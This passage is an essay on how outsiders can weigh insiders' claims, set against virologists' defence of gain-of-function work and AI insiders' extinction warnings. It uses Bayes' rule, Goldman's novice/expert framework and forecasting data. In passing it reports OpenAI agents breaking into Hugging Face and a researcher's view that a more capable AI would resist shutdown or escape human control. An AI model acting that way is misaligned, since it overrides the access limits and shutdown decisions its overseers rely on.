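In virology, NIH had a stake in research it oversaw. It paid for the ferret experiments, and its leaders argued for publishing them. Under the 2017 review process, NIH also decided which of its proposals the health department's committee would see. A strict decision could imply that NIH had been wrong to fund similar work before. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a comparable conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress voted in 1974 to split the commission up, largely for that reason.

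NIH's handling of EcoHealth Alliance shows what can go wrong when grant recipients help write the limits on their own research. In 2016 NIH staff told the group that some of its planned coronavirus experiments in Wuhan might fall under the funding pause. Peter Daszak, who ran EcoHealth, argued that they did not, and proposed that the researchers would stop and notify NIH if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. NIH agreed and wrote a version of this into the grant.

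In October 2021 NIH told Congress that mice infected with one of the altered viruses had become sicker than those infected with the original, and that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly. EcoHealth said it had reported the result in 2018. NIH also said that the viruses were too different from SARS-CoV-2 to have become it. The health department's inspector general concluded in 2023 that NIH had not monitored EcoHealth's grants effectively.

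None of this shows that NIH approved work it knew to be reckless. Its staff questioned the project in 2016, and NIH declined to fund the risky parts of two later proposals that it sent for review. But when an agency oversees its own grants, outsiders can't easily tell whether it approved a project because the work was sound or because approval was convenient. The July 2026 policy partly addresses this with a national review body whose members must have no conflicts of interest.

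Anthropic's draft bill has a similar weakness. It would let AI companies pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract may still hesitate to report a dangerous model.

### What virologists said privately about Covid-19

On 31 January 2020 Kristian Andersen, who studies the evolution of viruses at Scripps Research, emailed Fauci about the new coronavirus. He wrote that some of its features might look engineered, and that he and three colleagues found its genome inconsistent with what evolutionary theory predicts. He added that they needed to look much more closely and might change their minds. The next day they discussed it on a conference call with Fauci, Collins, Fouchier and others.

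Andersen was blunter in messages to his co-authors in early February, which came out during a congressional investigation in 2023. He called a lab escape "so friggin' likely" because researchers in Wuhan were already doing this type of work. Andrew Rambaut, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Edinburgh, worried about the political uproar if serious scientists accused China of even an accidental release. He suggested the group say that it could not distinguish natural evolution from an escape, and so was content to ascribe the virus to natural processes. Andersen called that reasonable, though he said he hated it when politics entered science.

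Andersen, Rambaut and three co-authors published *The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2* in *Nature Medicine* on 17 March 2020. They wrote that the virus was not a laboratory construct and that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible". A month later, Andersen privately told his colleagues that he still had not fully ruled out that someone had grown the virus in a laboratory.

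Andersen and his co-authors reply that they changed their minds because of evidence, including the discovery that pangolin coronaviruses had a very similar version of the part that attaches to human cells. That part was one of the features that had first looked suspicious. Andersen and one co-author, Robert Garry, defended the paper under oath before Congress in July 2023. Andersen has described the early exchange as a clear example of the scientific process. He rejects the suggestion that he changed his view to win an NIH grant, and points out that reviewers had already scored his application in November 2019.

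This answers part of the charge well. Scientists should be free to consider an idea in private and then reject it, and a few weeks is long enough to learn something important about a new virus. It does not fully explain why the published sentence differed from Andersen's message in April. The pangolin evidence made deliberate engineering look less likely, but it was less useful for judging whether a natural virus had escaped from a laboratory. If Andersen still had doubts, the paper expressed more certainty than he felt. Ian Lipkin, a co-author, said publicly in 2021 that his view had changed after he learned that researchers in Wuhan had handled bat viruses with fairly light precautions.

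The messages contain more about politics than about money. Rambaut was worried about an international row. Fouchier, who had much more to lose from restrictions, told the people on the February call that more debate about such accusations would distract researchers and do "unnecessary harm to science in general". He had also argued that a non-natural origin was highly unlikely, so he may have been defending what he believed as well as his field.

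A letter in *The Lancet* from the same month is more damaging. It was signed by 27 scientists and condemned "conspiracy theories" that Covid-19 did not have a natural origin. Daszak had organised it, although his group had funded the laboratory under suspicion. In emails later released under public records laws, he suggested to Ralph Baric that neither of them sign, to give the letter some distance from them. Baric agreed, because otherwise "it looks self-serving and we lose impact". Baric did not sign, but Daszak eventually did, and the signatories declared no competing interests. *The Lancet* published a fuller disclosure from Daszak in June 2021. Daszak could have believed the letter's claim and still known that his interest in it would make readers trust it less.

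Baric also shows why it would be unfair to treat virologists as a bloc. In May 2021 he and 17 other scientists, including Relman and Lipsitch, published a letter in *Science* asking for a proper investigation of both a natural and a laboratory origin. He had worked with the Wuhan laboratory, so an investigation could have embarrassed him.

These messages and letters are about the origin of one virus, not the ferret experiments, but they gave the public good reason to ask whether virologists' reassurances left anything out.

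### Applying the same test to both groups

An outsider who discounts virologists' reassurance because their grants depended on it should, to be consistent, also discount Amodei's warnings, because he has billions of dollars in a company that benefits from sounding powerful. The two discounts need not be equal, though, because their size depends on how much support each view has among people without a stake.

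Many of the warnings about AI remain even if we set aside those from people who sell it. Turing and Good had no AI company, Bengio is a professor, and Coxon campaigns against his former employer, so money from AI sales can't be the reason the fear exists. These people could all still be wrong, and others, such as LeCun and Marcus, think that today's warnings are.

Discounting people with a stake in the research weakens the virologists' reassurance more than it weakens the AI warnings. Most of the scientists who publicly defended the ferret experiments worked in the field or helped to fund it, and prominent experts outside it, such as Lipsitch and Relman, were more worried. But the critics, like the defenders, chose to speak out, so they may not represent outside experts as a whole. Some people with no laboratory at stake also accepted the work, including several members of the board that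 voted in 2012 to publish Fouchier's paper.

In early 2020 some virologists took the possibility of a laboratory accident more seriously in private messages than in print, which makes their public reassurance less trustworthy. Coxon says AI executives are also more worried in private than in public. If he is right, their public warnings understate their fear, which is the opposite of hype. But the virologists' messages are on the record, whereas the public has only the word of Coxon and a few colleagues for most of what AI executives say in private.

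## How much should an outsider learn from what an insider says?

An outsider who can't check an insider's claim can still ask how likely the insider would be to make it if it were false. Most virologists would probably defend their field whether or not a particular experiment was safe, so one more defence is weak evidence that it was. It is more surprising when a virologist calls an experiment reckless. But a surprising statement can still be uninformative, and a hundred people can repeat a warning without adding much evidence.

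### What an outsider can check

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each side, the opinions of people qualified to rate the experts, the experts' interests, and their track records.

Outsiders can start with an insider's arguments, but they often can't tell whether the premises are true. Goldman calls statements that a novice can't check "esoteric" and those a novice can check "exoteric". Claims about what a particular mutation does to a flu virus are esoteric to nearly everybody. Inglesby's point that laboratories had submitted only 160 partial H5N1 sequences in a year was exoteric, since a journalist could have counted them. In AI, outsiders can confirm that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but they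 can't check a researcher's opinion that a much more capable system would resist being shut down.

Novices can also learn something from how a debate goes. Goldman thinks an expert who answers every objection probably knows more than one who never manages to, but he warns that quick, smooth replies may only reflect good coaching. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about the whole approach, though it agrees with Goldman that novices have little hope of settling a technical question for themselves.

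In his resignation post, Coxon gave outsiders few arguments to assess and mostly asked them to trust him. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that the post was vague and offered no proof or specific examples that regulators could act on. She wanted emails, screenshots or accounts of particular decisions. Her criticism is fair for what he wrote about the companies' conduct, although such evidence could not prove what a future system will do.

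### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives a way to work out how much a statement like his is worth. In its simplest form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the outsider's odds that the danger is real before hearing the insider's statement, and the posterior odds are what those odds should be afterwards. A 5% probability equals odds of 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is the chance that the insider would make the statement if the danger is real, divided by the chance if it is not. A ratio of 1 means the statement gives no information about whether the danger is real.

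The numbers in the following example are invented. They illustrate the rule and are not estimates of how virologists or AI researchers behave.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 5% chance that a line of virus research is too dangerous to continue. Suppose also that a virologist, whether from self-interest, loyalty or honest confidence, would defend the research 95% of the time if it is safe and 85% of the time if it is dangerous. One defence then lowers the outsider's estimate from 5% to 4.5%, because a virologist is almost as likely to defend dangerous research as safe research (a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89). One dissent raises the estimate from 5% to 13.6%, because a virologist is three times as likely to dissent if the research is dangerous (0.15/0.05).

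If one virologist commented on each of 2,000 lines of research, 100 of them dangerous, the virologists would criticise 15 of the dangerous lines and 95 of the 1,900 safe ones. Dissent would be a useful signal, because 13.6% of the 110 criticised lines would be dangerous, compared with 5% of all lines, but most of the dissenters would be wrong.

Now suppose an AI insider would warn of catastrophe 60% of the time if the danger is real and 30% of the time if it is not. One warning has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises an outsider's estimate that the danger is real from 5% to 9.5%. One reassurance has a ratio of 0.57 and lowers the estimate from 5% to 2.9%. On these assumptions, an outsider learns more from an AI insider's reassurance than from a virologist's, because virologists would give theirs almost regardless of the facts.

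None of this shows whether viruses or AI are more dangerous. The 5% could refer to a flu pandemic in one case and human extinction in the other.

Other assumptions give very different results:

| Group | Chance of an alarming statement if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | 5% becomes, after an alarming statement | 5% becomes, after a reassuring one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists, as above | 15% | 5% | 13.6% | 4.5% |
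| Virologists who speak up more about real danger | 50% | 5% | 34.5% | 2.7% |
| Virologists who hardly respond to real danger | 6% | 5% | 5.9% | 4.9% |
| AI insiders, as above | 60% | 30% | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| AI insiders who seldom give false alarms | 60% | 10% | 24.0% | 2.3% |
| AI insiders who often give false alarms | 60% | 55% | 5.4% | 4.5% |

Rare dissent is informative only if virologists criticise dangerous work much more often than safe work. If they criticised 6% of dangerous work and 5% of safe work, dissent would be rare but should barely change an outsider's estimate of the danger. A few scientists might criticise almost any experiment because of their temperament or a quarrel with a colleague, and an outsider learns nothing about the virus from their criticism.

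The dispute over hype is largely about how often AI insiders would warn if there were no danger. Someone who thinks the warnings are marketing might put that rate at 55%, and would then learn very little from a warning. The evidence suggests that money does not explain most of the warnings. But sincere people can also be mistaken, so the rate would be above zero even if none of the warnings were marketing.

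The outsider's initial estimate matters as well. A dissent with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises one person's probability from 1% to 2.9% and another's from 20% to 42.9%, so two people can respond correctly to the same statement and still disagree.

Nobody can look up the true rates, because measuring them would take many cases in which insiders spoke first and the world later found out whether the research was dangerous. An outsider has to guess from the insiders' incentives, what they say in private, and the few cases in which scientists did raise the alarm.

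### Why biased advice can be useful

An outsider shouldn't ignore everyone who has a stake in the answer. Goldman does say that a novice with nothing else to go on should trust an unbiased expert over a biased one. He cites Mark Friedberg and colleagues, who in 1999 compared published reports on new cancer drugs. They found that 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to study their most promising drugs, which could explain part of the gap. Whatever the cause, a doctor would be foolish to ignore the rare company report that criticises the company's own drug.

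The political scientist Randall Calvert modelled this problem in 1985. He showed that, in some reasonable circumstances, a rational leader should seek out advisers who lean towards the leader's own view, even if their advice is no easier to get and the leader doesn't enjoy being agreed with. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's idea to foreign policy and argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to harmful consequences in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

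The invented numbers can illustrate her point. Suppose an official believes an experiment has a 5% chance of being dangerous and would stop it only if that chance rose above 10%. A neutral adviser warns 60% of the time when there is danger and 30% of the time when there is not, so a warning would raise the official's estimate only to 9.5%. The official would let the experiment continue whatever this adviser said, and so would gain nothing by asking. A virologist's dissent would raise the estimate to 13.6%, and the official would stop the experiment.

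How much an outsider can learn from an adviser depends on knowing which way the adviser leans, and on the adviser sometimes advising against that lean. A virologist who would defend any experiment is no use to an official. The usual lean is fairly clear in virology, but people disagree about it in AI. Someone who thinks companies profit from fear should give more weight to Amodei's view if he plays down the danger, while someone who thinks his warnings hurt his company should give more weight to the warnings.

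Adamala and Glass, for example, had wanted to build mirror cells before they advised everyone not to make mirror bacteria. Their advice therefore deserved more attention than the same advice from people who had never liked the idea.

### Many voices are not many witnesses

If one AI warning doubles the odds of catastrophe, ten independent warnings multiply them by 1,024 and raise an outsider's estimate of the risk from 5% to 98%. The same method, applied to the 156 virologists who signed the 2023 commentary, would cut a 5% risk to about one in 650 million. Both results are absurd because the opinions are not independent. People in the same field read the same papers and talk to each other, and those who sign a joint statement are endorsing a text that a few of them wrote.

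Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once a novice has heard the guru, the followers' agreement gives the novice no further evidence, however many followers there are. The same is true of a less devoted follower who agrees with the guru only 40% of the time, if that rate is the same when the guru is right as when he is wrong. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector".

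A second expert's agreement counts only if it is more likely when the first expert is right than when the first is wrong. This can happen if the second expert has separate evidence, like another eyewitness to a crime, or if they check the first expert's reasons for flaws and would report any they found. Goldman concludes that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of each other.

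Statisticians have a simple formula for the average of several correlated measurements. If each pair among n opinions has the same correlation, ρ, the n opinions are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, every opinion counts in full, and if ρ is 1, all of them together count as one. At ρ = 0.3, 100 opinions count as 100 divided by 30.7, or about 3.3 independent ones. Adding more barely changes this, because the total can never exceed 1 divided by 0.3, which is also about 3.3. If each independent warning doubles the odds, 100 warnings with ρ = 0.3 would raise an initial estimate of 5% to about 33%, and a million would raise it to about 35%.

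The formula is only a rough guide, because it describes how averaging reduces errors in numerical estimates and does not strictly apply to likelihood ratios. The correct answer depends on how the experts influence each other and how often they are wrong together. Nobody has measured ρ for AI researchers or virologists. At ρ = 0.1, the same 100 warnings would raise a 5% probability to 97%, while at ρ = 0.5 they would raise it to only 17%. The correlations also vary from pair to pair, since two colleagues at Anthropic probably have more in common than either has with Bengio.

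Coxon's history shows how AI insiders come to share opinions. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he read the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, and it helped shape his fear of AI. After university he joined a circle of "rationalists" in London, people who prize rigorous reasoning. Logan Graham, who now runs Anthropic's tests for national security threats, went to the same rooftop parties as Coxon. Three of the six people on Coxon's British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, went on to work for AI companies. One of them, Joe Benton, left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon resigned and later gave a similar warning.

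Coxon and Benton are therefore not fully independent witnesses, but Coxon wasn't simply following a guru either. He spent years on pretraining, even though a friend told him it could be dangerous for the world. A former colleague called him a "normal researcher". At OpenAI he marvelled at an early reasoning model, and later he watched AI improve at mathematics much faster than he had expected. If these experiences are what alarmed him, his warning is stronger evidence than if he had simply kept a belief from his schooldays. He says he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and AI safety advocates for advice. They quickly spread his message to many more people, but that didn't make it better evidence.

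Virologists influence each other too, because they train in one another's laboratories and review one another's grant applications. Goldman worries particularly about biases that a whole field shares, such as a habit of overstating results to outsiders to win money. A novice who asks for a second opinion within the field will then get the same bias. Researchers who study catastrophic AI risk also compete for grants, so this concern applies to them as well.

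*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Park and Squintani, 2024) compares an adviser who shares a leader's views but whose information is imprecise or overlaps with the leader's own with a more biased adviser whose information is independent or more precise. It finds that the adviser with similar views is not always the better choice. Likewise, someone who has already read several warnings from Anthropic might learn more from LeCun, despite his commercial interests, than from one more Anthropic employee.

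How a dissenter comes to the public's attention also matters. With the invented rates, a group of 100 independent virologists would include about five dissenters if the work were safe and about 15 if it were dangerous. A reporter looking for a critic would almost certainly find one in either case, so readers learn almost nothing from the critic's existence. They would learn a lot from the share of virologists who dissent, which is why an anonymous survey on the ferret experiments would be more useful than another open letter for or against them.

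### Two kinds of dissent

Many people called Coxon a whistleblower. Hindustan Times reported that he rejects the label because he revealed no company secrets and, in his view, only repeated in public what AI researchers say in private. His colleagues' reactions support that view. Hubinger and Marks endorsed the warning, and Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). Even Anthropic conceded the general point. A spokesperson said the company had always been transparent that AI would bring "unprecedented risks", The Next Web reported.

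So Coxon dissented from his employer's plans much more than from his colleagues' beliefs, while Wain-Hobson contradicted most of the virologists who had spoken in public. In the invented example, Wain-Hobson's criticism would be a virologist's dissent, with a ratio of 3, and Coxon's post would be an ordinary AI warning, with a ratio of 2. The post would count for less than that to anyone who had already heard warnings from Hinton, Bengio and several Anthropic employees. It gave a well-informed reader little reason to become much more worried about extinction.

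The post was better evidence about what AI researchers believe. Coxon had worked among them for three years, and several confirmed his account under their own names. It was weaker evidence about Anthropic's conduct. He had joined the company because of its reputation for safety, so his later view that it was acting irresponsibly is telling. But he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later.

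A critic in virology usually offends both colleagues and employers, but a critic in an AI company can offend one without the other. An Anthropic researcher who announced that AI posed no serious risk would contradict many colleagues, but the announcement might suit a company that wanted to sell more software and avoid regulation. An outsider who hears that someone has "broken ranks" therefore needs to know whether that person went against colleagues, the employer, or both.

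Virologists' public statements may also differ from their private opinions. Wain-Hobson, in *Specialist Opinion*, suggests that some of them have kept quiet for more than a decade because of a chill in the field. If he is right, then he, much like Coxon, is saying openly what some of his colleagues already think. His dissent would then show that he was willing to speak, but his judgement would be less unusual among experts.

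### What dissent cost Coxon and Wain-Hobson

People generally find a warning more convincing if the speaker gave something up to make it. Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, and that employees had to stay for six before they could keep any of their shares. He would have reached six months in about early November, shortly before the shares began trading. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Axios pointed out that researchers who had earlier resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked at their companies for years and had presumably received their shares.

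Coxon still had shares in OpenAI, though he has not disclosed how many. At Stanford University on 9 November, the political scientist Robert Reich asked whether this hurt his credibility. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reported that Coxon agreed it was "blood money" but said, "I like money, bro." He added that he would donate it if he thought that would change anything. The Standard (2026) reported that after people ridiculed him online, he promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, which he did not name.

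Coxon's OpenAI shares were a less obvious conflict of interest than the ridicule suggested. He was campaigning to slow OpenAI down, and success would probably have made his shares worth less. The shares gave him a reason to exaggerate the danger only if fear raises the company's value. Giving them up removes that suspicion, but he promised to do so two months after his warning and under public pressure, so the promise is weak evidence of what he believed in September. The money will also go to the kind of organisation he may work for, since he plans to join a nonprofit and perhaps do safety research.

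His decision to give up unvested Anthropic shares is better evidence that he was sincere, because he made it before he was famous. It is not conclusive, since a person may resign for several reasons, and he said the financial cost barely affected his decision. He also told the Stanford audience that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave and might go back to an AI company. Kokotajlo's earlier refusal to sign OpenAI's agreement was a stronger sign of sincerity, because he believed he was risking most of his family's wealth.

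Coxon showed that he meant what he said by giving up money, but sincere people can be wrong, so knowing that he was sincere also helps an outsider only a little. Suppose that, of every 100 AI insiders in the invented example, ten would warn for attention or profit whether or not the danger was real. The 60 who warn when it is real would then include 50 sincere people, and the 30 who warn when it is not would include 20 who are sincere but mistaken. If only sincere people will give up money to speak, a warning from someone who does is 2.5 times as likely when the danger is real (50 to 20). It raises the probability of danger from 5% to 11.6%, compared with 9.5% for a warning that involves no sacrifice.

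Wain-Hobson's losses from speaking out are harder to establish. He is now an emeritus professor, so his colleagues can no longer damage his career, and the campaign group that publishes his essays welcomes his opinions. But he was already attacking the ferret experiments in *Nature* in 2013, when he still worked at the Institut Pasteur in Paris. He was best known for his research on HIV, so a ban on engineering bird flu would not have ended his work. He may have lost friends, invitations or influence, but an outsider cannot look up how much he lost.

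### A test with forecasters

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. A novice cannot work out today whether a solar eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. If experts' predictions keep coming true, outsiders can reasonably trust them on questions that are still open.

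The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve predictions, tried something similar with catastrophic risks. From June to October 2022, it ran a tournament with 80 specialists in AI, biological threats, nuclear war and other dangers, and 89 "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record of predicting world events. The superforecasters were about as well prepared as outsiders can be. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams. The institute rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

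*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) compared specialists' forecasts with those of superforecasters. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For engineered pathogens, the specialists' median was 1% and the superforecasters' was 0.01%. The specialists' median was about eight times as high for AI and 100 times as high for pathogens. The two groups' forecasts hardly moved closer together after months of discussion.

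These results may be weaker evidence than they seem against the idea that people who understand biology are relaxed about engineered viruses. The biological specialists were roughly a dozen people, some of them graduate students, and were not a sample of virologists. "Engineered pathogens" also includes deliberate weapons as well as laboratory accidents. The institute had recruited many of its specialists through organisations that work on existential risk. About 42% of all the specialists had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that has long worried about such risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who already fear a catastrophe are more likely to make a career of studying it, so the gap between the two groups' forecasts may reflect who became a specialist as much as what specialists know.

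In 2025 the institute scored the tournament's short-term questions. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The specialists had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by then, and the superforecasters 2.3%. The specialists' probability was about 3.7 times as high, so a novice who had trusted both groups equally should now trust the specialists somewhat more on the speed of AI progress. The specialists also made better forecasts of AI's scores on three tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading. But people who expect rapid progress will tend to do well on all four questions, so these are not four independent successes.

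The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions the institute could score, which also covered subjects such as climate technology. The better forecasters were not consistently more or less worried about extinction. The superforecasters' 0.38% deserves less confidence now, because they underestimated how quickly AI would improve, but that does not make the specialists' 3% correct. Someone can correctly predict that a machine will soon solve very hard mathematics problems and still be wrong about whether it would escape human control.

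The virologists who defended the ferret experiments have no comparable score, because they mostly offered judgements about risks and benefits. They could make forecasts that outsiders can check, such as how many laboratory workers in the next five years will catch the pathogens they study, or how often health officials will use the ferret results to choose a vaccine strain. Lipsitch and other critics could answer the same questions.
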